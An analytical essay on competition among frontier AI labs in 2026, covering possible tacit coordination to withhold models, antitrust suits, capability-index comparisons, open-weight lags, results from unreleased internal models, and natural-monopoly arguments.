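The closest example of labs holding back together without an agreement is an exchange on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide, arguing that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

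The complaint closely follows the legal line. The subscribers object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

Public statements can help rivals coordinate by showing each company what the others would accept. But there is good reason to think these statements had an innocent purpose. Amodei openly raised the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least make them possible. In July, senior employees at several labs had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and had asked the government to support a global effort. They would all have had less need to ask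 for help if they could rely on the labs to hold back without discussing it.

The labs' releases since the exchange don't suggest a pact to withhold models. In November, both OpenAI and Anthropic released new frontier models. OpenAI gave a specific safety reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though the timing might look suspicious because the news came sixteen days after the exchange. Slowing development is also different from withholding finished models, since a lab could do either without the other.

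The events of spring 2026 fit coordination even less well. OpenAI could have responded to the restriction of Mythos by holding back GPT-5.5, leaving both companies selling older models, but it didn't. Fable 5 was released too late, and with too much blocked, to be a good example of retaliation.

The stronger internal models that employees described to Axios in November are harder to interpret. Two labs might both hold back such models because they were silently coordinating, because they had run into the same safety problems, or because each valued internal use enough to hold back regardless of the other. Release dates would look much the same in all three cases. Contact between labs would not show which explanation is right either, since labs sometimes have good reasons to talk, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for their joint statement on cryptography in December.

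Labs can also make joint withholding easier without coordinating their releases. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Restrictions on those models would remove some of the outsiders most likely to make joint withholding fail. Critics, including David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies.

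The companies have a serious safety argument, since a developer can't repair the safeguards on an open-weight model or stop its misuse. OpenAI also has its own open model, and a spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was not an argument against openness. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about some rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. The companies may sincerely want rules that would also weaken their competitors.

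Competition law generally allows joint lobbying, although the limits on the American carmakers changed over time. The 1969 decree barred the companies from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint statements again, but still prohibited agreements to delay installing pollution controls or to stop any company from submitting its own views. The European Commission let the German carmakers prepare a common position on future laws, provided they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

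Anthropic and OpenAI could cooperate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details of how it works. If labs used the forum to warn each other about fraudulent accounts, they would be doing what any companies might do when the same people steal from all of them.

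Such warnings would also slow followers, which would help joint withholding last longer. The effect would be modest if labs blocked only fraudulent accounts, because followers could still train models by other means. It would be much larger if governments treated distillation as theft and restricted every model they suspected was distilled. Advocates of open models told Axios that such a policy could also restrict models that developers had built independently.

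## How close are the leading labs in the models they release?

The models OpenAI and Anthropic sell have been within a few months of each other in capability since the end of 2025. Google has launched models close to the lead but fallen behind between launches, and the best open-weight models trail by four months or more. These gaps matter for both the sole-holder test and how likely labs are to withhold their best models together.

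### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor guide to several years of progress because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale and can score a model that has been run on only some of the benchmarks.

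In the usual form of the theory, a model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose that a is 0.1. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, models with capabilities of 150, 155 and 160 should score 50%, 62% and 73%. On an older benchmark of difficulty 120, they should score 95%, 97% and 98%, which barely tells them apart.

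The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch normally scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and some of those results come from the model's developer.

The index leaves out price, speed and skills that no benchmark covers. It also gives little indication of whether a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

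### Who has led, and for how long

GPT-4 had the highest score of any released model for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 has held the longest lead since then, at 98 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took this as a sign that competition had become much fiercer. But a lab can replace its own model at the top, and OpenAI often did. Epoch's scores and release dates imply that after Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead in June 2024, the leading model changed 12 more times by June 2026, but the leading lab changed only five times. OpenAI led for about four-fifths of those two years, in three periods that each lasted about six months or longer. Anthropic led for 84 days and Google for 45.

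Very small differences can change this count, because Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6. If the scores had been reversed, Anthropic would have led for four weeks. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch later recalculated its scores, and GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front.

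A more useful measure for the sole-holder test is how long each leading model went before another lab released one that scored at least as high. The table shows this time for the models that led between August 2025 and June 2026, using Epoch's mid-2026 scores.

| Leading model | Released | First match from another lab | Days until the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
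| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 0.3 points short | 47 |

The median lead is eight weeks, and only GPT-5's lasted more than three months. Leads could last longer a little earlier. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, stayed ahead of every other lab's models for more than five months.

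### From points to months

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18. At that pace, a one-point gain takes about three and a half weeks. The next table converts the mid-2026 scores into gaps in months, first from the leader at that time and then from whichever model led on the day of each release.

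| Developer and model | Released | ECI | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Months behind the leader at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
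| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Google was five months behind in mid-2026, but most of that gap opened after it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. On release day, the model was 0.6 points behind the leader. The five-month gap would have mattered to a customer choosing a model in June, but the release-day gap is a better guide to how quickly Google could match a rival, because Google may have been close to finishing its next model.

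These figures are imprecise. Epoch puts GPT-5.5 Pro between 158.4 and 170.3, Fable 5 between 158.2 and 169.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 152.5 and 163.0. The first two are effectively tied. Gemini's range overlaps with theirs, but this is weaker evidence of a tie because changing the mix of benchmarks can move several models' scores in the same direction.

### The ranking at the end of 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 15 points a year, the five-point gap equals four months of progress.

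But the pace may have changed. The best score rose from 161 in late April to 174 in early November, or about 23 points a year. At that rate, the same gap would be equal to less than three months of progress. This estimate is rough because Epoch changed its method between those dates. Frontier scores also change as new results arrive. Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points below its November score.

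OpenAI soon narrowed the gap. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong lists that model and Fable 5.2 as the top two on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate index, run by a company that tests AI models. They were ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 59. Three labs had models near the top, although points on this index aren't comparable with ECI points.

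### Different tests, different leaders

The two indices ranked an earlier pair of models in opposite orders. Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of Epoch's index that estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Fable 5.1, but only 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

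The 99% allows for noise in the benchmark results but not for the choice of benchmarks, and a different set might favour Fable, as the Artificial Analysis index did. It therefore doesn't mean that Astra is almost certainly the better model for most purposes. The treatment of perfect scores also matters, because no finite capability produces a score of 100% in the formula above, so anyone fitting it has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticised the new version of the ECI on this point.

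Much of the disagreement is about which skills to count. Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170, and for software engineering, where it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. If software scores rise at the same pace as the overall index, that three-point gap represents more than two months of progress. The software score may matter more for hoarding than the overall ranking, because a lab that wants to speed up its own research needs a model that is good at writing software.

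Later models were also stronger at some tasks than others. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis' tests of scientific research workflows, robotics and building interactive 3D scenes, while Fable 5.2 did better on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

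The test setup can also create or hide a gap between models. On Artificial Analysis' coding index in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 67, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. But each model ran inside its own developer's coding tool, so the scores reflect the tools as well as the models. That is a fair test for customers, who would probably use the same tools, but it makes it harder to tell which lab has the better model.

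A lab can also get a higher score by letting a model do more work on each question. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and they were 2.7 points apart on the ECI, equivalent to about two months of progress. Safeguards may lower scores. Artificial Analysis ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with a fallback, presumably an older model that answers flagged questions. The score would then measure what customers can buy but understate what Fable 5.1 can do.

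### How far behind are open-weight models?

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading model that wasn't significantly better. This test is generous because a follower counts as caught up even if its score is somewhat lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

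The stricter figure fits the gap in points better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points, or a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year. GLM-5.2 is typical. It scored slightly below the seven-month-old Gemini 3 Pro when Z.ai released it in June 2026.

The lag is longer, at an estimated eight to ten months, on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for because the questions are secret. Epoch thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, in which case the ECI would overstate those models' abilities. Estimates for hacking tasks fall in between, at six to seven months.

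Software makers often publish a repair before it reaches their users, and an attacker can study the repair to work out the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used this method without human help to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. They published the Firefox result seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although finding new flaws is harder than exploiting ones that a developer has already repaired.

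These differences affect whether labs could withhold their best models together. In the repeated game described earlier, two labs that respond to each other within a quarter can keep withholding only if they expect an outsider to take more than about six months to match them. With three labs, the threshold rises to about ten months. A four-month lag would therefore be too short for either group to keep withholding, while an eight-month lag would be too short only for the group of three.

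But every measured lag comes from a period when followers could distill the labs' best models. If labs stopped selling those models, the lag would probably be longer.

### Are labs converging only where they are measured?

The strongest evidence that labs are becoming more alike comes from LM Arena, a public leaderboard. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

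*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracks 422 leaderboard models from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't narrow just because the same labs released more models.

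Developers also improved most where they trailed their rivals most. The researchers compared each developer's rating in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, with the best rival's rating just before a new release. For every 10 points further behind a developer was in a category, its new model improved by about 4.8 points more. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers checked and concluded that chance alone didn't explain the pattern.

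The labs' models still had different strengths. Relative to their overall strength, Google's and Meta's models were better at creative writing and long conversations than at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had a different profile. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer stayed either above or below its expected level in every quarter. These differences grew at first and later shrank.

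Raman and colleagues measured eight categories, all of them on the leaderboard, so their study doesn't show whether labs also converged on skills that nobody tests. Labs might be copying each other's general methods, in which case they would converge on everything, or they might be training for the leaderboard. The study doesn't show that the leaderboard caused either pattern.

The voting could also make models look closer than they are. When two models both answer ordinary questions well, users have little basis for choosing between them, so the ratings would converge even if one model were much better at the most valuable work, such as research that few users ask about.

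As a partial check on this, the study also examined use of OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to models from many developers. The effective number of developers in use there grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure accounts for each developer's share of use, so four developers with equal shares count as four, but the total is only slightly above one if a single developer has nearly all the use. Customers evidently found more developers worth using, although some may have chosen a cheaper model rather than an equally good one, and OpenRouter handles only part of the market.

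Released models have probably converged, but less than the leaderboards suggest. Open-weight developers' weaker results on private benchmarks are good evidence that some followers have caught up more on public benchmarks than in general ability. There is less evidence of this for the top three closed labs, whose order changes from test to test, with none of the three far behind on every test.

### The models that outsiders can't test

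The most serious limit on all these comparisons is that they cover only models outsiders can test. Epoch acknowledges that leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its mid-2026 data include an entry for an early version of Mythos Preview without a score.

Epoch's record shows OpenAI leading throughout the spring of 2026, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February. If Anthropic had never released a model of that class, it would have looked several months behind OpenAI by the summer. These rankings therefore can't show whether a lab is hoarding its best model or has fallen behind.

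## How close are they in the models they keep internal?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models seem close in mathematics, and perhaps in codebreaking, but nobody outside the labs can compare them directly. Outsiders have to rely on dates in published documents, accounts from staff and testers, and results that labs announce before they sell the model that produced them.

### Dating a model nobody can buy

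System cards give the most reliable dates for when a lab's staff began using a model, but they are published late. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks before the company disclosed when they had started.

Labs also disclose when some outside testers received a model, which proves that it existed by then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen with research help from Claude, collects these dates. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI works unsupervised, received GPT-5 four weeks before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute started testing Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before launch. Each interval is a model's minimum age at launch, because a lab may use a model for months before showing it to a tester.

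SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had a version of GPT-5.5 on 2 April. Five days later, Anthropic announced Mythos and predicted that no competitor would release a match for at least six months. OpenAI already had a competing model in testing by then, and Anthropic apparently didn't know how good it was. SecureBio's version may have been weaker than the one OpenAI sold three weeks after that test version was available, but probably not by much.

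Accounts from staff are harder to use. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. He didn't specify which of the two versions with that name he meant, so the model could have stayed internal for anywhere from two to nine months. The employees who told Axios in November about much stronger internal models gave even less measurable detail.

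### How far ahead are the internal models?

In *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate the value of what frontier lab employees know and outsiders don't. Buck guesses that a lab's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

He reached this figure by judgment, after considering what insiders know about safety work, model capabilities and algorithms. It was close to the median view of the lab employees he had asked, but he didn't run a proper survey. He hears a lot of industry gossip, so most outsiders would gain more than he would.

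The 2.5 months doesn't measure how far ahead internal models are. Buck thinks the most important inside knowledge concerns safety methods, and that employees no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. OpenAI's employees once did, because the company finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Buck credits competition with shortening these delays and doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. He expects the delays to grow again if one company gets clearly ahead, because it would be under less pressure to release.

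He wrote this while Mythos was still restricted, and the gaps since then have been longer than his view of capabilities would suggest. The gap for Mythos was fifteen weeks. On 1 September OpenAI began using a new internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra, which was on sale by 17 November, was the first public model to equal it, the gap was about eleven weeks. If GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker, the gap is still open.

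At the recent rate of improvement on the ECI, a gap of eleven to fifteen weeks would equal roughly three to seven points. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points in early November, so an unreleased OpenAI model could have reversed the ranking.

### Two refutations on one day

The best evidence that the two labs' internal models are close is a result in theoretical computer science. The problem 3-SAT has *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Every algorithm would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest lists, for some fixed *c* above zero.

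On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Each had found an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). That power shrinks relative to *n* as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found their algorithms on the same day, 16 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an "internal research Claude model", which worked without human input. OpenAI also used an internal model, Samoilova (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine N + 1. OpenAI announced its result slightly before Anthropic did, but Anthropic had found its own ten days earlier, so it wasn't copying.

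Neither company gained any practical power from this. In the note *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### The cryptography statement

A second pair of findings matters more for hoarding. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on today. The flaws don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

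The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They may have found different weaknesses, and one may have done so well before the other, since the statement places both discoveries only "in recent months". Both companies reported promptly to the US government, so officials may know which was first. Other outsiders can't tell whether one company was the only one with such a discovery for a day or for three months.

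### Results from unreleased models

If the labs' internal models are equally good, one might expect a result from one lab to be followed soon by a similar result from another. The table lists major 2026 results from models that were not on general sale at the time. The Riemann hypothesis entry may be an exception, because *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) credits "Claude", a name that also covers models anyone can buy.

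| Announced | Lab | Result | Did a competing lab match it within a month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic | Attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES | No known match |
| 10 August | Anthropic | At least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6% | No known match |
| 8 September | OpenAI | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time | Partly, on the same day |
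| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 results, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | No known match for the set |
| 26 October | Both | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Yes, on the same day |
| 20 November | Anthropic | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Not by 5 December |
| 2 December | Anthropic | The invariant subspace problem has a negative answer | Not by 5 December |
| 5 December | Both | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Yes, but with secret dates and details |

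The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version. The invariant subspace problem was whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model constructed a transformation that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed three independent checkers.

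Only the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the cryptography findings have clear matches, and the cryptography match may involve different flaws. On this evidence alone, the labs could be level or up to several months apart.

### What a match or its absence proves

Announcements can coincide because one lab hurries to publish after another. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The Next Web reported that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems. Their own results came out the same day as OpenAI's, and Willison (2026) describes them as "hastily published". In November, Buckmaster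 and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

The announcement of the Riemann proof also prompted the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil to announce, within hours, a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. If he had been a competing lab, the timing of the two announcements would have wrongly suggested that both sides had equally good models.

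The Exponential Time Hypothesis result is better evidence because the discovery dates coincide as well as the publication dates. But it is only one problem, and two models that differ a great deal on harder problems might both have been just able to solve it. Matching results can also come from the same model. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two academic teams that solved the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

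The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because the other lab may never have tried the problem. Suppose Birch's model is exactly as good as Alder's. If Birch tries a fifth of the problems Alder has solved and succeeds on half of those, 90% of Alder's results will have no match.

Labs also publish their successes more readily than their failures. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems it gave its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, each solved for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If a competitor hasn't publicly matched a result in the table, outsiders can't tell whether it tried and failed or succeeded and kept quiet.

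Even the lab that makes a discovery may misjudge how close it is to the next one. When Anthropic described the August result on zeta zeros in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof 102 days later.

Some results also depend on the person directing the model. Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He steered the search from a simpler setting, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI may have an equally good model but lack someone with the same idea. Computing power can also hide differences between models, since a lab with a weaker model may reach the same proof by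 running more agents for longer.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other abilities, such as software engineering, where GPT-6 Astra did less well. Because proofs are easy to check, labs can easily train models to find them and can easily advertise the results. An internal model's usefulness for AI research is much harder to demonstrate, and a lab that wanted to hoard the model would have no reason to do so.

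OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore probably within a few months of each other in mathematics in October. It is much less certain that they were as close in AI research. Google, which is also in the top group for released models, isn't in the table. Its internal models may be behind, or it may just not have announced comparable results.

### A lead that rivals can't see

A lab can respond to a rival's lead by moving researchers, buying more chips or releasing its own model early, but only if it knows it is behind. The rumours about the Millennium Prize problems led OpenAI to start a multimillion-dollar effort, though nobody had announced a result. Nothing comparable happened with o1 for most of a year. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the training method behind the model. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek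 published a similar open-weight model four months later.

Gossip makes complete secrecy unlikely. According to Buck and Anders, some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and Buck often hears news of one company from friends at another. They warn that this gossip might stop if AI starts improving itself very quickly, which is also when a hidden lead would matter most.

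Labs learn very little about each other's internal models from disclosure rules. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally, but the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official who reads one might learn that a lab considers an internal model dangerous, but not how far ahead of other labs' models it is. System cards contain much more detail, but a lab may never publish one for a model it never releases.

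AI Frontiers proposed in 2025 that the US government require labs to disclose more about their most capable internal models and how they use them. It also suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models voluntarily submitted by labs, start testing earlier in development.

Publishing the results of such tests would let competitors respond when one lab pulled ahead, but it would also remove some of the uncertainty that makes tacit coordination difficult. If the government kept the results confidential, it would avoid that danger, but competitors would not know they had fallen behind.

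## Can a lead of weeks become a lasting one?

A competitor that learns three months late that it is behind has lost little ground if the leader is improving at an ordinary pace, but it may have lost a lot if AI has begun to speed up the leader's research. The lead, measured in time, can be the same in both cases, because a follower that will soon be moving very fast can close a wide capability gap in three months.

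### How a steady lead hides a growing gap

Suppose one lab, Alder, is three months ahead of another, Birch. If one level is the progress a lab makes in a month without much help from its own AI, Alder is at level 3 and Birch is at level 0. Suppose also that a level 3 model makes its owner's research four times as fast. Alder then advances four levels a month, while Birch advances one level a month until it reaches level 3 three months later and speeds up too.

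By that time Alder has reached level 15, so it is 12 months of ordinary progress ahead of Birch, up from 3. But Birch now gains 4 levels a month and will reach level 15 in another three months, so Alder's lead measured in time hasn't changed.

The gap equals the lead time multiplied by the speed of research. If that speed doubled every three months, from 4 to 8 to 16 times the ordinary pace, the gap would grow from 12 to 24 to 48 months of ordinary progress, and Birch would still be three months behind. Twelve months of ordinary progress is about 15 points on the ECI, or three times Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in early November 2026.

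Selling the model passes some of the speed-up to followers. Suppose Alder puts its model on sale the day it is finished. Birch's researchers get a speed-up of only 2 from it, because they pay for every request and can't adapt the model to their own work. Birch still reaches level 3 in six weeks, and then has its own model and a speed-up of 4.

| Months since Alder's speed-up began | Alder | Birch, if Alder withholds | Birch, if Alder sells at once |
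|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 19 | 7 | 13 |

The sale halves the final gap from 12 to 6 and the lead time from three months to six weeks. If Alder waited six weeks before selling, the gap would be 9. If it waited three months, the sale would not help Birch's research, because Birch would have an equally good model by then. Anthropic used Mythos for fifteen weeks before selling Fable 5. In this example, a delay that long would deny Birch the whole benefit.

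### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q) is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however two companies divide Q into Q₁ and Q₂. Railways are the usual example, since a second line between the same towns mostly duplicates the cost of the first.

Korinek and Vipra (2025) argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI has many of the features that produce such markets. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, but answering each question afterwards cost almost nothing, so the developer with the most customers could spread its training costs most thinly. One model can also serve many industries. Developers had increased the computing power used for frontier models 4.1-fold a year for fifteen years, a trend that could lead to trillion-dollar models by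 the end of the decade. Newcomers often had to pay specialists a premium to leave the leading developers.

Railways and social networks also have those advantages. Korinek and Vipra added one specific to AI, which they called an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models builds the next model faster, whether or not it sells anything, and may leave its competitors further and further behind.

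The market Korinek and Vipra described in September 2024 was fiercely competitive. Fourteen companies had matched or beaten the original GPT-4, users preferred the top-ranked model to the second only 52% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra didn't think this refuted their argument, since digital platforms had also competed at a loss until a shake-out left a few survivors that could charge more. This makes their argument hard to test, because fierce early competition doesn't show whether a market will stay competitive.

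In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued instead that training costs are small enough, compared with the market, to leave room for several companies. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. But OpenAI's research and development in the four months before the launch cost about five times as much as the final training run.

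Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that a follower can match the best model six months later for a fraction of the cost. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Capability also follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power. If a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, which is close to an early estimate for language models, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets an error only 12% higher.

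The halving alone doesn't take a follower that far. After six months, a model would still cost about 60% of what the leader paid, so most of the saving must come from accepting a slightly weaker model or from learning how the leader built its own. Whether a slightly weaker model is good enough depends on its use. Someone drafting letters may not notice a 12% difference in error, but the difference could matter a great deal if it determines whether a model can do research unaided.

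Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which far outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the cost of the research needed to find the method. Goldstein and Salib answered that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now build a similar model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. Others can use that research because DeepSeek published its methods, but a lab that hoards its best model would probably keep its methods secret too.

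They also doubted that the company with the most users would gain an unbeatable advantage from their data. Since OpenAI's o1, labs have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment that checks its answers. Progress now depends more on engineers who build good environments than on a huge collection of users' conversations. This helps newcomers, but it also means that a lab loses less by keeping its best model from users, because it can improve its models without their data.

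### Following a model nobody can see

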